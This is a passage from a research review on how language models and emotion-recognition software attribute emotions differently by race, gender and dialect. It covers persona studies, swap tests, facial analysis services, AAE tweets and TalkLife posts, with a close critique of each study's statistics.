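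It therefore goes too far to say that the models' pattern has no basis in experience. The claim that Llama2-13b exaggerates the difference is much better supported. Even if men get angry somewhat more often, that would not justify missing half of the anger in one condition and almost none in the other.

### Does a persona prompt invite the stereotype?

Later experiments with personas found similar gender patterns. In *From Anger to Joy* (2025), adding a gender to personas of different nationalities made models guess anger and disgust more often for men, and sadness and fear more often for women. Guesses of joy hardly changed. *AI Will Always Love You* (2025), on romantic AI companions, reports that models assigned a male role chose anger more often than those assigned a female role.

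All of these experiments are open to the objection that the model may have done what the prompt asked, and that gender might never come up otherwise. For example, one of the three prompts that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used told the model to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". An actor given that instruction, and told only that the character was a man, would probably fall back on clichés about men.

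The wording of that one prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Llama2-13b showed the same pattern of errors with another of the three. That prompt contained only "You are a man" or "You are a woman" and a request for responses that mirrored the persona's knowledge and abilities. The instructions were also identical for both genders, so they can't by themselves explain why the model assigned anger to the man and sadness to the woman. They can, however, make the model give the label more weight.

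Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested how much the form of the prompt matters. They had five open models write self-descriptions and social media bios for people from 15 combinations of race and gender. Some prompts assigned the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some used the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and some presented the identity as answers in an interview. The prompts also either stated the group or only implied it through a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez".

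Lutz and colleagues then counted the words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for a white or male reference group. Names and the interview format reduced these counts and narrowed the gaps between groups. Switching from "You are" to "Think of" had no significant effect on the gaps. They did not test emotion attribution, but if it works the same way, dropping the role-play would change little, while replacing "a Black woman" with a name would shrink the bias. The persona experiments would then overstate the bias in ordinary conversations where the system sees only a name.

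### Race in words and in pictures

*Seeing Race, Feeling Bias* (Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2025) shares three researchers with the 2024 experiment but did not use role-play. The team asked models which main emotion "a Black male" or "an Asian female" would feel during an event. The models still attributed more anger and frustration to men and more fear to women. They also attributed more sadness to women, except when the prompt described the woman as Black.

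The study was mainly about race. The researchers tested four open models that accept both text and images: Llama 3.2 Vision, Gemma 3, LLaVA and MiniCPM-V. They took 2,100 events from ISEAR, 300 for each emotion, and 400 photographs of people with neutral expressions. The photographs showed 100 people from each of four groups (Asian, Black, Latin and white), half of them women. The prompt conveyed race through a written label, a photograph or both.

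When given written labels, the models attributed anger to Black people 34,300 times and to Asian people 24,600 times. They attributed shame most often to Asian people (24,800 times) and guilt most often to white people (about 20,000 times, compared with 13,800 for Latin people).

Converting these counts to rates requires the number of answers per group, which should be 100 × 2,100 × 4 models × 3 wordings = 2.52 million for each type of cue. But the pooled counts can't be sums over all of these answers, because Llama 3.2 alone attributed shame to Asian people about 70,000 times, more than the pooled count. They look more like averages for one model and one wording, which would mean 100 × 2,100 = 210,000 answers per group. On that assumption, the models chose anger in 16.3% of answers about Black people and 11.7% of answers about Asian people. They chose shame in 11.8% of answers about Asian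 people, and guilt in 9.5% of answers about white people and 6.6% of answers about Latin people. The anger count for Black people is about 1.4 times the count for Asian people, and this ratio doesn't depend on the assumption as long as the groups have similar numbers of answers.

For comparison, the people who lived through the events labelled 300 of the 2,100 (14.3%) as anger. The models may therefore have attributed anger to Black people too often and to Asian people too rarely, although the models could also choose words such as "frustration", which the survey did not offer.

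Pictures had a weaker effect. The researchers tested for significance with the chi-squared statistic, which also gives a rough idea of how much weaker the effect was, because a larger gap produces a higher value when the number of answers stays the same.

| Race cue | Anger for Black people | Chi-squared, Black v. Asian | Refusals, Black | Refusals, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written label | 34,300 | 11,205 | 3.3% | 1.3% |
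| Photograph | 29,800 | 1,654 | 7.9% | 3.0% |
| Both | 27,000 | 5,265 | 5.3% | 1.9% |

The refusal rates cover all 2.52 million prompts per group. Llama 3.2 produced about 70% of the refusals. Refusing is arguably the best response to a question about how "a Black male" would feel, but the models refused more often for some groups than for others.

To test whether the gaps were smaller with photographs because the models couldn't recognise race, Kamruzzaman and colleagues asked them to classify each face as Asian, Black, Latin or white. The models were right 77% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers infer that models can recognise race in a face but mostly don't use it to guess an emotion unless the text also mentions race. This is plausible, though a model that can identify someone's race when asked may not do so while answering a different question. The models did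 use the photographs, since they still attributed more anger to the men in them and more sadness to the women.

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness*, found the same contrast in the related task of judging politeness. Models were far more likely to call a remark very offensive when the text attributed it to a Black speaker, and written cues amplified the bias more than pictures did. For both tasks, a database field that reads "race: Black" may therefore do more harm than a profile photograph.

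A model's reasons for choosing anger can sound sympathetic. When the event was discovering that a close acquaintance had misunderstood the person for two years, LLaVA guessed anger for a Black man and explained that he has to deal with injustice and small slights every day. Neither was part of the event. The model assumed them from the label and presented them as information about this man.

*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar errors with a different method. GPT-4o wrote scenarios for 135 emotion words without using the words themselves, and a Llama model named the emotion in each scenario while answering as a member of a particular demographic group. When answering as a Black person, the Llama model often mislabeled sadness as anger, and when answering as an Asian person, it tended to label negative emotions as shame.

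ISEAR can't be used to check the models' guesses for race as it can for gender, because Kamruzzaman and colleagues had no self-report labels broken down by race. The best comparison is the American survey that Mabry and Kiecolt analysed, in which Black respondents neither felt nor expressed more anger than white respondents. That finding does not support the extra anger that the models attributed to Black people.

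Kamruzzaman and colleagues also compared Black people with lighter and darker skin, using photographs alone. The models attributed the most anger to the people with the darkest skin and the least to those with the lightest, among both men and women. The differences between these two groups were highly significant, but each of the three skin tones had only 16 photographs of women and 16 of men. Asking about the same faces in thousands of prompts makes the averages for those faces very precise, but it does not make the faces more representative. A tenser jaw or a lower brow in two or three of the darker-skinned people could produce the same result. Digitally changing only the skin tone of each face would be a better test.

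A similar problem affects the written labels. The researchers ran each text prompt 50 times to match the number of photographs. They report that 47 of 48 comparisons between racial groups were statistically significant, but repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence, so the sizes of the gaps are more informative than the p-values.

### Newer models reacting to the news

*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, 2026) tested more recent models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano. These are small, cheap models, so the results may not hold for the strongest current ones.

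The events were 600 news headlines, half of them true and half false. The researchers told each model to pretend to be one of 12 personas, such as a 25-year-old Black man or a 60-year-old white woman, which together covered three races, two genders and two ages. The model then rated the persona's reaction on six scales with three options each. The options on the anger scale, for example, were calm, neutral and angry. The other scales covered mood, fear, confidence, sense of control and mental state.

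Models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers ran each prompt with all six orders of the options and kept a rating only if at least four runs agreed. They also showed each headline both without comment and with a note that fact-checkers had found it true or false.

Four models, six scales and four headline conditions make 96 comparisons between Black and white personas. Of the 92 with data good enough to interpret, 84 showed a statistically significant difference. In 82 of those 84, the model attributed more negative feelings to the Black personas. Both exceptions came from Claude Haiku 4.5 after it was told that a headline was false.

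The 82 results are not independent, because they come from four models and one set of headlines, and a persona rated as angry will often also get a low mood rating. Still, the results went in the same direction in all four models, which is hard to explain by chance.

AlDahoul and colleagues report the gaps as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and values below 1 mean more negative ratings for the Black personas. The median for false headlines without a note was 0.64. At that ratio, if a white persona had a 50% chance of a rating above some point on the scale, a Black persona's chance would be about 39%. Some of the largest gaps were in anger. After the note that a headline was false, the odds ratio for anger was 0.144 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.094 for Nemotron, which would lower the same 50% chance to about 13% and 9%.

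The models' tendency to attribute more negative feelings to Black personas fits a general association between Black people and negative feelings better than it fits concern about particular topics. A story about police violence may well trouble a Black reader more, so the models could have been simulating a reasonable reaction. To test this, two of the researchers, without knowing which headlines were true, marked those that concerned race, immigration or policing, and found only 42. On the other 558, the models still attributed significantly more negative feelings to Black personas in 80 of the 92 comparisons, and the median odds ratio was 0.59, almost the same as the 0.61 on the marked headlines.

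The results for gender were less uniform and partly conflicted with the 2024 experiment. Before any note about a false headline, GPT-5.4 mini rated women as angrier than men, while Nemotron rated them as less angry. The change of format may explain some of this. When a model has to name one main emotion, choosing sadness for a woman rules out anger. With separate scales, it can rate her as both unhappier and angrier. The newer result therefore shows that the effect of the "angry man" stereotype depends on how the question is asked, not that the stereotype has disappeared from language models.

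The objection to persona prompts applies here too, because "Pretend you are" was the only wording that AlDahoul and colleagues tried.

### From a simulated feeling to a real person

When a model responds to a headline as a 25-year-old Black man, its answer shows what the model associates with that label, not how a real person reacted. AlDahoul and colleagues warn against treating such answers as evidence of how Black people react to the news.

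Comparisons with human data support the warning. According to *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025), people from African-Islamic cultures report the highest levels of anger in the human data, yet the models predicted significantly less anger for personas from those cultures. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) examined emotions that tie people to one another and found that almost all the models exaggerated how much European Americans favour the positive ones over the negative ones. These models also reversed the difference between European Americans and the study's other cultural group. A company that tests an announcement on simulated employees could therefore misjudge who will be upset.

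The simulated reactions are also only indirect evidence that models would misjudge a person's message, because none of the three main experiments gave the models anything the person had said or written.

The findings apply most directly when someone asks a system to predict how a real person will feel. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot how an employee will react to the news that her complaint has led to no action, and the chatbot has access to a staff record that lists her race. This is close to the written-label condition in Kamruzzaman and colleagues' experiment. If the estimated rates are right, the models chose anger about five more times per hundred cases for a Black person than for an Asian person. A manager who receives one of those extra predictions of anger may go into the meeting expecting a confrontation.

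## Reading the same expression when only the person's identity changes

When a system has an actual expression to read, such as the employee's complaint, researchers can keep the expression the same and change only who expresses it.

### One changed word

Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested many systems by adding their sentences to a 2018 competition. Fifty teams entered software that scored tweets from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence (how positive the writer's state of mind is). The teams also ran it on a second file of sentences, and learned only afterwards that this was a bias test. This produced 219 sets of scores. The table counts the systems that gave significantly higher scores to one group.

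| Score | Women higher | Men higher | No significant gap | African American names higher | European American names higher | No significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

The race results fit a stereotype that links African Americans with negative emotions. The gender results for anger contradict the "angry man" stereotype, because more systems gave higher scores to sentences about women. The templates may explain part of this. In "This woman made me feel angry", the woman causes the anger and someone else feels it, so a higher score doesn't mean that the software treats women as angrier.

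Most gaps were tiny. Among systems with a significant gap, the average difference was at most 0.03, although changing one word could move a single score by as much as 0.34.

The systems without a significant gap weren't necessarily fairer. On anger, swapping the gender changed their scores by about 0.04 per pair, compared with typically less than 0.02 for systems with a significant gap. The changes cancelled out because sometimes the woman scored higher and sometimes the man did. Most of the systems without a significant gap also did poorly on ordinary tweets, which suggests that their scores were erratic.

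*No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) repeats the test on small language models and finds that the direction of the gender gap depends on the model. For sentences with the word "angry", an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave average scores of 36 for women and 30 for men, while a 1.1-billion-parameter model gave 42 for women and 49 for men. With "furious", the Llama model averaged 89 for women and 91 for men. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so a gap of a point or two may be due to chance.

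### Two photographs are never the same input

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran portraits of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. The players were similar in age, clothing and athleticism, and all looked at the camera. In an article for The Conversation, Rhue reports that across 400 photographs, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players on average, and Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous.

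Black players might have smiled less, so Rhue also compared players with similar smiles. Face++ gave Darren Collison, who is Black, a smile score of 48.7 out of 100 and Gordon Hayward, who is white, a score of 48.1. But it rated Collison's expression as 27% angry and Hayward's as 0.13% angry. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players however much they smiled. The racial gap in Microsoft's contempt scores appeared when the expression was ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened, as one would expect if a stereotype fills in for missing evidence.

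Comparing two players' portraits isn't strictly a swap test, because only the identity cue a should change in the difference f(x, a) − f(x, a′), and the portraits also differ in x. One player may lower his brows slightly, or the light may fall differently on his face. Face shape can also affect a model's judgment. In 88% of 600 trials in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o chose the face that the researchers expected it to find more competent.

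Matching players on their smiles removes only one of these differences, and it relies on smile scores from the software being tested. If Face++ underestimates smiles on Black faces, a Black player with the same score as a white player is actually smiling more, so the comparison understates the bias. Overestimating those smiles would make the comparison overstate it.

Another way to make photographs more comparable is to use only those whose expression people agree on. *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* tests two programs, FaceReader and DeepFace, on faces that all the human raters had labeled with the same expression. FaceReader was right on all 89 Caucasian faces but on only 85% of the 173 East Asian faces. DeepFace was right on 87% of the Caucasian faces and 71% of the East Asian faces. Unclear expressions are unlikely to explain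 these errors, but the photographs still came from different people and different collections.

Editing a single photograph comes closer to changing only the person's identity. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations. They used an image generator to make ten versions of each, changing the race and gender of the face but keeping the expression, clothes, pose and background. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models which of two versions showed someone who earned more, was better educated or seemed safer to approach. The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as safer to approach.

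Chen and colleagues' method would also work for emotion, although they did not ask what anyone in the pictures felt. The main risk is that the generator might make a man look sterner when it makes him Black, and the tester would then mistake the generator's stereotype for the model's. Chen and colleagues checked their own pictures for changes in expression and found that these did not explain their results.

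### A thousand scenes with the gender changed

Herbert and colleagues swapped gender in text instead of in faces. They took 1,000 photo captions written by software, then made one version of each with the gender swapped and another with no gender ("this person"). Six models labelled every version with any number of the 26 emotions. For each model and emotion, the researchers used a chi-squared test to compare how many captions about men and how many about women received the label.

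GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama showed no significant gap for any emotion. For TinyLlama, this is weak evidence of a lack of bias, because it picked about 12 of the 26 emotions for every caption. Herbert and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mini is biased on doubt, Mistral on pleasure, and Llama on anticipation and sensitivity. None of the six models had a significant gap for anger or sadness.

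The number of tests undermines their conclusion. Six models and 26 emotions make 156 tests, or 155 because DeepSeek never chose "sensitivity". By chance alone, the expected number of significant results is

155 × 0.05 ≈ 8

The results contain only four. The smallest p-value is about 0.004, more than ten times the threshold of 0.05/155 ≈ 0.0003 under Kiritchenko and Mohammad's correction. There is therefore no good reason to call three of these models biased and the other three unbiased.

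### Changes that cancel out

The models might still use gender in ways that the chi-squared test can't detect. The test compares totals as if the captions about men and women were unrelated, but they describe the same 1,000 scenes.

A paired test compares the two versions of each caption. If b captions get the label "anger" only in the man's version and c captions get it only in the woman's, McNemar's test calculates

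(b − c)² / (b + c)

A larger value is stronger evidence that the label favours one gender. These invented results for 1,000 captions show how the two tests can differ:

| Angry in both versions | Only for the man (b) | Only for the woman (c) | Total for men and women | p from totals | p from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 and 80 | 0.12 | below 0.0001 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 100 and 80 | 0.12 | 0.046 |
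| 70 | 30 | 30 | 100 and 100 | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, changing the person from a man to a woman removes the anger label 20 times and never adds it. The paired test easily detects this, but the test on totals misses it.

In the bottom row, neither test finds anything because 30 changes in one direction cancel 30 in the other. The model may just be sensitive to small changes in wording, or its answers may reflect two opposite stereotypes, for example if it reports more anger for men at work and for women at home. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to count all 60 changes, compare that number with the changes caused by a harmless rewording, and check whether the two directions occur in different kinds of scenes.

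The published p-values suggest that the pairing matters. Twelve of GPT-5 mini's 26 values are above 0.9, whereas chance would produce only two or three. Very rare labels can cause this, but so can using the same captions twice, because the totals for men and women then tend to be closer than those of two separate samples. If reusing the captions is the cause, we should expect fewer than eight false alarms from unbiased models.

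The experiment also provides little evidence about anger because few of the scenes contain it. Two versions of Mistral that Herbert and colleagues had trained further reported anger in only 20 and 17 of the 1,000 captions that didn't specify gender. Even if a model reported anger for 20 men and only 10 women, the difference would not be statistically significant.

### How strongly someone felt it

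A system can name the same emotion for two people but rate it as weaker in one of them. Psychologists have found that people tend to empathise less with members of other groups. To test whether language models reproduce this tendency, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, varied the identities of both the person who had the feeling and the person judging it.

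The study used 6,050 short accounts of emotional events, written by the people who had experienced them. Each prompt gave the model a persona, such as "You are a white person", and stated the writer's race, nationality or religion. It also named the emotion, so the model only had to rate its strength from 0 to 100.

For each pair of groups, Hou and colleagues averaged the ratings over all the events. They put these averages on a standard scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, σ. The gap score, δ, is the average for pairs from the same group minus the average for pairs from different groups. Multiplying δ by σ turns it back into points on the 100-point scale:

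| Model | δ for race | σ for race | Race gap in points | Nationality gap in points | Religion gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.73 | 15.37 | 26.6 | 29.4 | 36.9 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 1.16 | 4.46 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 1.14 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 1.13 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The smaller Llama model's gap score for race is less than three times the larger one's, but after conversion to points, its gap is about 35 times as large. For the larger Llama and Mistral, the race gap is like rating someone's sadness 79 instead of 80, so almost all of the practical concern is about the smaller Llama.

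When that model played a person from Palestine judging the feelings of a person from Israel, its average rating was about 11, compared with 44 across all pairs of nationalities. Its ratings were also low when it played a Ukrainian judging a Russian.

The persona probably causes much of this. When the prompt told the smaller Llama model to answer in "strict accordance" with its identity, the race gap grew to about 52 points, though its refusal rate also rose to 43%. The results therefore don't show how a chatbot without a persona would rate the strength of the employee's anger.

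### Swap tests from 2026

More recent experiments have dropped the persona and changed only the name or description of the person being judged. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) put names typical of different ethnic groups into 211 short biographical texts and had 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answer yes-or-no questions about each person.

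Eighteen of the 19 models called people with Black names aggressive more often than people with white names. The average difference was only 0.012, or about one extra "yes" in 83 answers, and the difference was significant in just one model. Sixteen models also called people with Arab names more emotional, with an average difference of 0.019. The agreement between models is unlikely to be due to chance, even though they probably learned from similar text. But Törnberg chose the names that were most distinctive of each group, so more ordinary names could have an even smaller effect. "Aggressive" is also a judgement of character, so these answers are closer to an evaluation of the person than to emotion recognition.

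Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, studied pain, which isn't usually classed as an emotion but, like emotion, can't be observed directly. They tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models read medical cases that described symptoms and behaviour, such as pacing or lying still in a dark room, and rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and others gave only a name.

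Young and Matthews compared each patient with a white man in the same case, using the same random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a model's answer). They also measured how often a model changed its answer when the prompt stayed the same. In the main study, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

Unlike Herbert and colleagues, they then tested whether the gaps were small enough to ignore. A non-significant result can mean that there is no gap or that the experiment was too small to detect one. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any gap larger than a chosen limit. These tests ruled out differences of more than one point on the 10-point scale for every comparison of pain ratings, and of more than a quarter of a point for 237 of 238 comparisons on a set of 50 cases written by clinicians. This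 is much better evidence of equal treatment than a list of high p-values, though only for pain ratings with this kind of prompt.

### Does a fuller description weaken the label?

Stereotypes seem to affect people's judgements most when an expression is ambiguous, and some comparisons between experiments suggest that the same is true of models. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) made six models choose between two first names to complete a sentence. The models had little other information, and they consistently preferred some kinds of names, including those associated with white people. The models that read detailed medical cases gave almost identical pain ratings when only the patient's identity changed. But the answer formats could also explain this difference, because a very slight preference can decide every forced choice without changing a rating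 on a 10-point scale.

The contrast between the persona and caption experiments is also uncertain. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found large gender gaps in anger when models had only an event and a persona, while Herbert and colleagues found none with captions. But the experiments used mostly different models, and Herbert and colleagues didn't ask the models to play a role. Both included a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which had a small gap in the persona experiment, with anger rates of 13.7% for men and 11.5% for women. In 1,000 captions, those rates would give totals of 137 and 115 and a p-value of about 0.14, so the caption experiment would probably have missed a gap of that size.

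Comparisons within a single experiment are more useful because the system stays the same. Microsoft's software treated Black and white players more alike as their smiles became clearer, which supports the idea. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, rewriting the accounts as full sentences that included the emotion ("I felt sad when...") reduced the smaller Llama model's race gap from about 27 points to 16. Rewriting those sentences in the third person reduced it to about 13, which is still large given that the prompt names the emotion.

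Kiritchenko and Mohammad's results offer almost no support for their suggestion that gender words had more influence in sentences without emotion words. Across all the systems that scored anger, the average difference where women scored higher was 0.024 in those sentences and 0.023 in the full set.

A fuller description probably weakens the label's effect in many systems, but the evidence is too mixed to assume this of any particular one. A direct test would give the same model only the employee's situation, then a mild complaint, then an openly furious one, and vary the name at each step. If the model uses the name mainly to fill in missing information, the name's effect should shrink from one step to the next.

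## Dialect, writing style and voice when the system is not told who is speaking

A system can judge groups differently even when the input doesn't state the speaker's group. Communities express the same feeling in different words and tones, so software trained mostly on examples from one community will misread others more often. Dorn and colleagues give the example of "You're a fool", which white readers may take as an insult but which is often friendly teasing in African American communities. A classifier that has learned to treat the phrase as an insult will misclassify the teasing.

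Changing a message's dialect also changes its wording, so researchers studying dialect bias compare error rates on real messages from each group instead of running a swap test.

### Anger and joy in African American English

Dorn and colleagues studied 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. They didn't know which writers spoke African American English (AAE), so they scored each tweet for how much of the dialect it contained. A program looked for 15 features, such as the habitual "be", "done" for a completed action ("she done left already") and a missing "is" or "are" ("She a nurse"). It gave each feature a value from 0 to 1, and the average was the tweet's dialect density. The researchers counted a tweet as AAE if its density was at least 0.07. A single feature could add at most 1/15, or about 0.067, so a tweet had to score above 0 on at least two features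 to qualify.

Scores were higher in neighbourhoods with more Black residents (a correlation of 0.68), which suggests that the measure has some validity. It can't show whether an individual speaker is African American, since many African Americans don't use African American English and other people have adopted some of its features.

The researchers then drew a sample of 875 tweets, about half of them in African American English (AAE), for people to label. Three of the twelve annotators were African American speakers of AAE, and the researchers used only those three annotators' labels for the AAE tweets.

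By these labels, SpanEmo falsely detected anger in 25% of the anger-free General American English tweets and 60% of the anger-free AAE tweets. GPT-4o-mini made far fewer such mistakes, but its false positive rate was 2.8 times as high on AAE tweets. Its average rate was 12%, so the two rates were probably around 7% and 20%. The false positive rate was 2.3 times as high on AAE tweets for a RoBERTa classifier, and 2.6 times as high for a GPT-based model fine-tuned on more diverse texts.

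The models also missed joy more often in AAE tweets. GPT-4o-mini missed it four times as often, although its average miss rate was only 9%. SpanEmo missed joy 1.8 times as often and sadness 3.1 times as often. These gaps do not appear in averages over all emotions. GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 0.69 on the AAE tweets, compared with 0.55 and 0.70 on the whole sample.

#### How far to trust the labels

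About three quarters of the AAE tweets were labeled by two annotators and the rest by only one, while the other tweets had 3.4 annotators on average. If a lone annotator misses real anger, a model that correctly detects it will be marked wrong, which would inflate the false positive rate on AAE.

A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose SpanEmo's true false positive rate on AAE were also 25%, and that it detected 79% of real anger, which is its average recall for all emotions in the AAE tweets. If a share m of the tweets labelled "not angry" were in fact angry, the measured rate would be

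25% + m × (79% − 25%)

To reach 60%, m would have to be about 65%. Speakers of the dialect are very unlikely to have missed anger in two thirds of these tweets, especially since they agreed with one another more about anger than about any other emotion. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives an m of about 21%, so poor labels could explain more of its gap.

SpanEmo's high rates also reflect its very low threshold of 0.05, but GPT-4o-mini used no such threshold and still had a gap.

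In tweets written in African American English (AAE), annotators who speak AAE marked anger, and every other emotion except disgust, more often than annotators from outside the community did. Yet the models agreed more with the outsiders about anger, disgust and joy. The two groups of annotators seem to differ less in how much anger they see than in which tweets they see it in.

#### Swearing

Swearing explains some of this difference. In AAE, some swear words carry no hostility. In "I divorced his ass", for example, "his ass" means "him", and many Black speakers use the n-word among themselves as a reclaimed term.

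Dorn and colleagues used regressions to estimate how strongly each dialect feature predicted the emotion labels. The n-word had an average coefficient of 0.17 for the AAE speakers, 0.29 for the other annotators and 0.20 for the models. For the "his ass" construction, the coefficients were 0.17, 0.21 and 0.24, in the same order. The strongest predictor of the AAE speakers' labels was a grammatical feature, "done" used to mark a completed action, at 0.29. These averages include only statistically significant coefficients, so they exaggerate each feature's influence. Together, the features explained 27% of the variation in SpanEmo's anger labels and 17% in GPT-4o-mini's.

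The dialect score includes the two swearing features, so tweets with swearing were more likely to count as AAE. The models might therefore make the same mistake when someone swears in General American English. Comparing only tweets with swearing, in both dialects, would show how much the other dialect features add to the error. In either case, AAE speakers who often use these phrases would be worse off.

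#### From tweets to neighbourhoods

Four models, including SpanEmo, labelled all 2.7 million tweets. They predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with a larger share of Black residents (median correlation 0.27) and less in those with a larger share of white residents (−0.51). For joy, the correlations were −0.10 with the share of Black residents and 0.27 with the share of white residents.

A correlation of 0.27 means that the share of Black residents accounts for only about 7% of the variation in predicted anger. These tweets have no correct labels, so the correlations don't show how much of the extra anger is an error, and people in some neighbourhoods may have had more to be angry about. Two of the four models, a Llama and a DeepSeek model, had also done very badly on the labelled sample. Still, a city that used SpanEmo to map its residents' mood would find more anger in neighbourhoods with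 more Black residents, and the error rates on the labelled tweets suggest that some of the extra anger would be an error.

The tweets are more than a decade old and slang changes quickly, so the exact rates may not hold for AAE as people write it today. They may also not hold for models newer than GPT-4o-mini.

### Emotions in men's posts

Smirnov and colleagues studied gender on a much larger scale. They analysed 1.71 million TalkLife posts by about 147,000 people who had given their gender as male or female and labelled each of their own posts with one of 16 moods. The systems received only the text. To compare very different systems, the researchers reduced all outputs to positive, negative or neutral.

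Before looking at the data, they fixed their plan for nine trained classifiers and word lists. They then compared how often each system mistook a negative post for a positive one, or the reverse:

- For positive and negative posts as a whole, men had significantly higher error rates in all 18 comparisons.
- For five broader emotions, men had significantly higher rates in 43 of 45 comparisons.
- For single mood tags, men had significantly higher rates in 115 of 144 comparisons.

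Women never had a significantly higher error rate. The 207 comparisons reuse the same posts, so they aren't independent, but a result this one-sided is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Nine language models showed the same pattern. Smirnov and colleagues ran the models on their own computers to protect users' privacy, so they could test only open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The size of the gap in the much larger commercial models is unknown.

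This result is the opposite of what the persona experiments found, where models told only a person's gender predicted anger more often for men. From text alone, models are more likely to miss the emotion a man reported. The study can't show whether systems confuse men's sadness with anger, because it counts both as negative.

#### Human readers make the same mistake

Smirnov and colleagues suspected that the systems had learned the gap from human annotators. They tested this with 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, such as reading that hunters had killed a famous lion. The writers' gender was recorded, but the annotators didn't know it. Five annotators read each description with the emotion word removed and chose the emotion from a list of seven. They were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's texts and 23.6% for women's.

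The p-value for this difference is 0.001, but the calculation assumes that five guesses about the same text are independent. With one majority label per text, the gap is about as large (error rates of 23.4% and 18.2%) but much less certain (p = 0.047).

People and software are both worse at recognising men's emotions, but this doesn't prove that the software learned its errors from people. Men's posts may contain fewer clues to what they feel. For example, a man who tags a post "lonely" because he feels that way may also have written about football in it. Smirnov and colleagues cite research in which women expressed their emotions more and men reported more difficulty in describing theirs. The results for word lists support this explanation, because they also show more errors on men's posts. A word list only looks up words, so it can't have learned how annotators misread men's messages.

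#### What the gap does to a comparison

Companies and researchers often use these systems to compare how common an emotion is in two groups. Smirnov and colleagues calculate a "bias attribution factor" to show how the errors distort these comparisons.

Suppose the same share f of women's and men's posts express an emotion. The system misses a share e of women's emotional posts and a larger share, e + Δ, of men's. It will then detect the emotion in f(1 − e) of women's posts and f(1 − e − Δ) of men's. The factor is the relative difference between the two:

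f(1 − e) / f(1 − e − Δ) − 1 = Δ / (1 − e − Δ)

The share f cancels out, so the distortion doesn't depend on how common the emotion is.

Suppose 20% of women's posts and 20% of men's posts are furious, and the system misses 30% of the furious posts by women and 40% of those by men. It will find fury in 14% of women's posts and 12% of men's. An analyst would then report that women are about 17% more likely than men to write furious posts (14/12 ≈ 1.17), even though the true rates are equal.

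This is close to the real average for posts with the tag "furious":

| Mood tag | Average bias attribution factor |
|---|---|
| Excited | 23.7% |
| Furious | 16.6% |
| Lonely | 15.5% |
| Anxious | 12.4% |
| Sad | 8.6% |
| Angry | 5.3% |
| Annoyed | 3.8% |

The factor exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of system and mood tag, and reached about 50% in the worst cases. The large gap between "furious" and "angry" is odd, since the feelings are so similar. Perhaps men and women use the tag "furious" differently, but the study doesn't test this.

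The factor is a worst case because it compares an all-female group with an all-male one. If the share of women on a platform rose from 40% to 60%, the system in the example would find fury in 13.2% of posts instead of 12.8%, an apparent rise of about 3%. By comparison, Smirnov and colleagues mention a 40% rise in sadness in the United States after the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The gap in detection is therefore a serious problem when comparing men with women, but usually a minor one when tracking the mood of a mixed population.

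### False anger and missed feelings

The systems found too much emotion in AAE and too little in men's posts, but the two studies could not measure all the same errors. Every post in the TalkLife data had a mood tag, so the systems could miss a feeling or mistake its direction, but could not report a feeling where there was none. Dorn and colleagues could count both false positives and misses, and their misses resemble those in the TalkLife data. Systems missed joy more often in AAE, and SpanEmo also missed sadness. Unlike in the TalkLife data, systems also detected anger in AAE where there was none.

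Which error rate a fair system should equalise across groups depends on how the system is used. Wrongly detecting anger does the most harm when anger counts against people, while missing sadness does the most harm when the system is meant to find people who need help.

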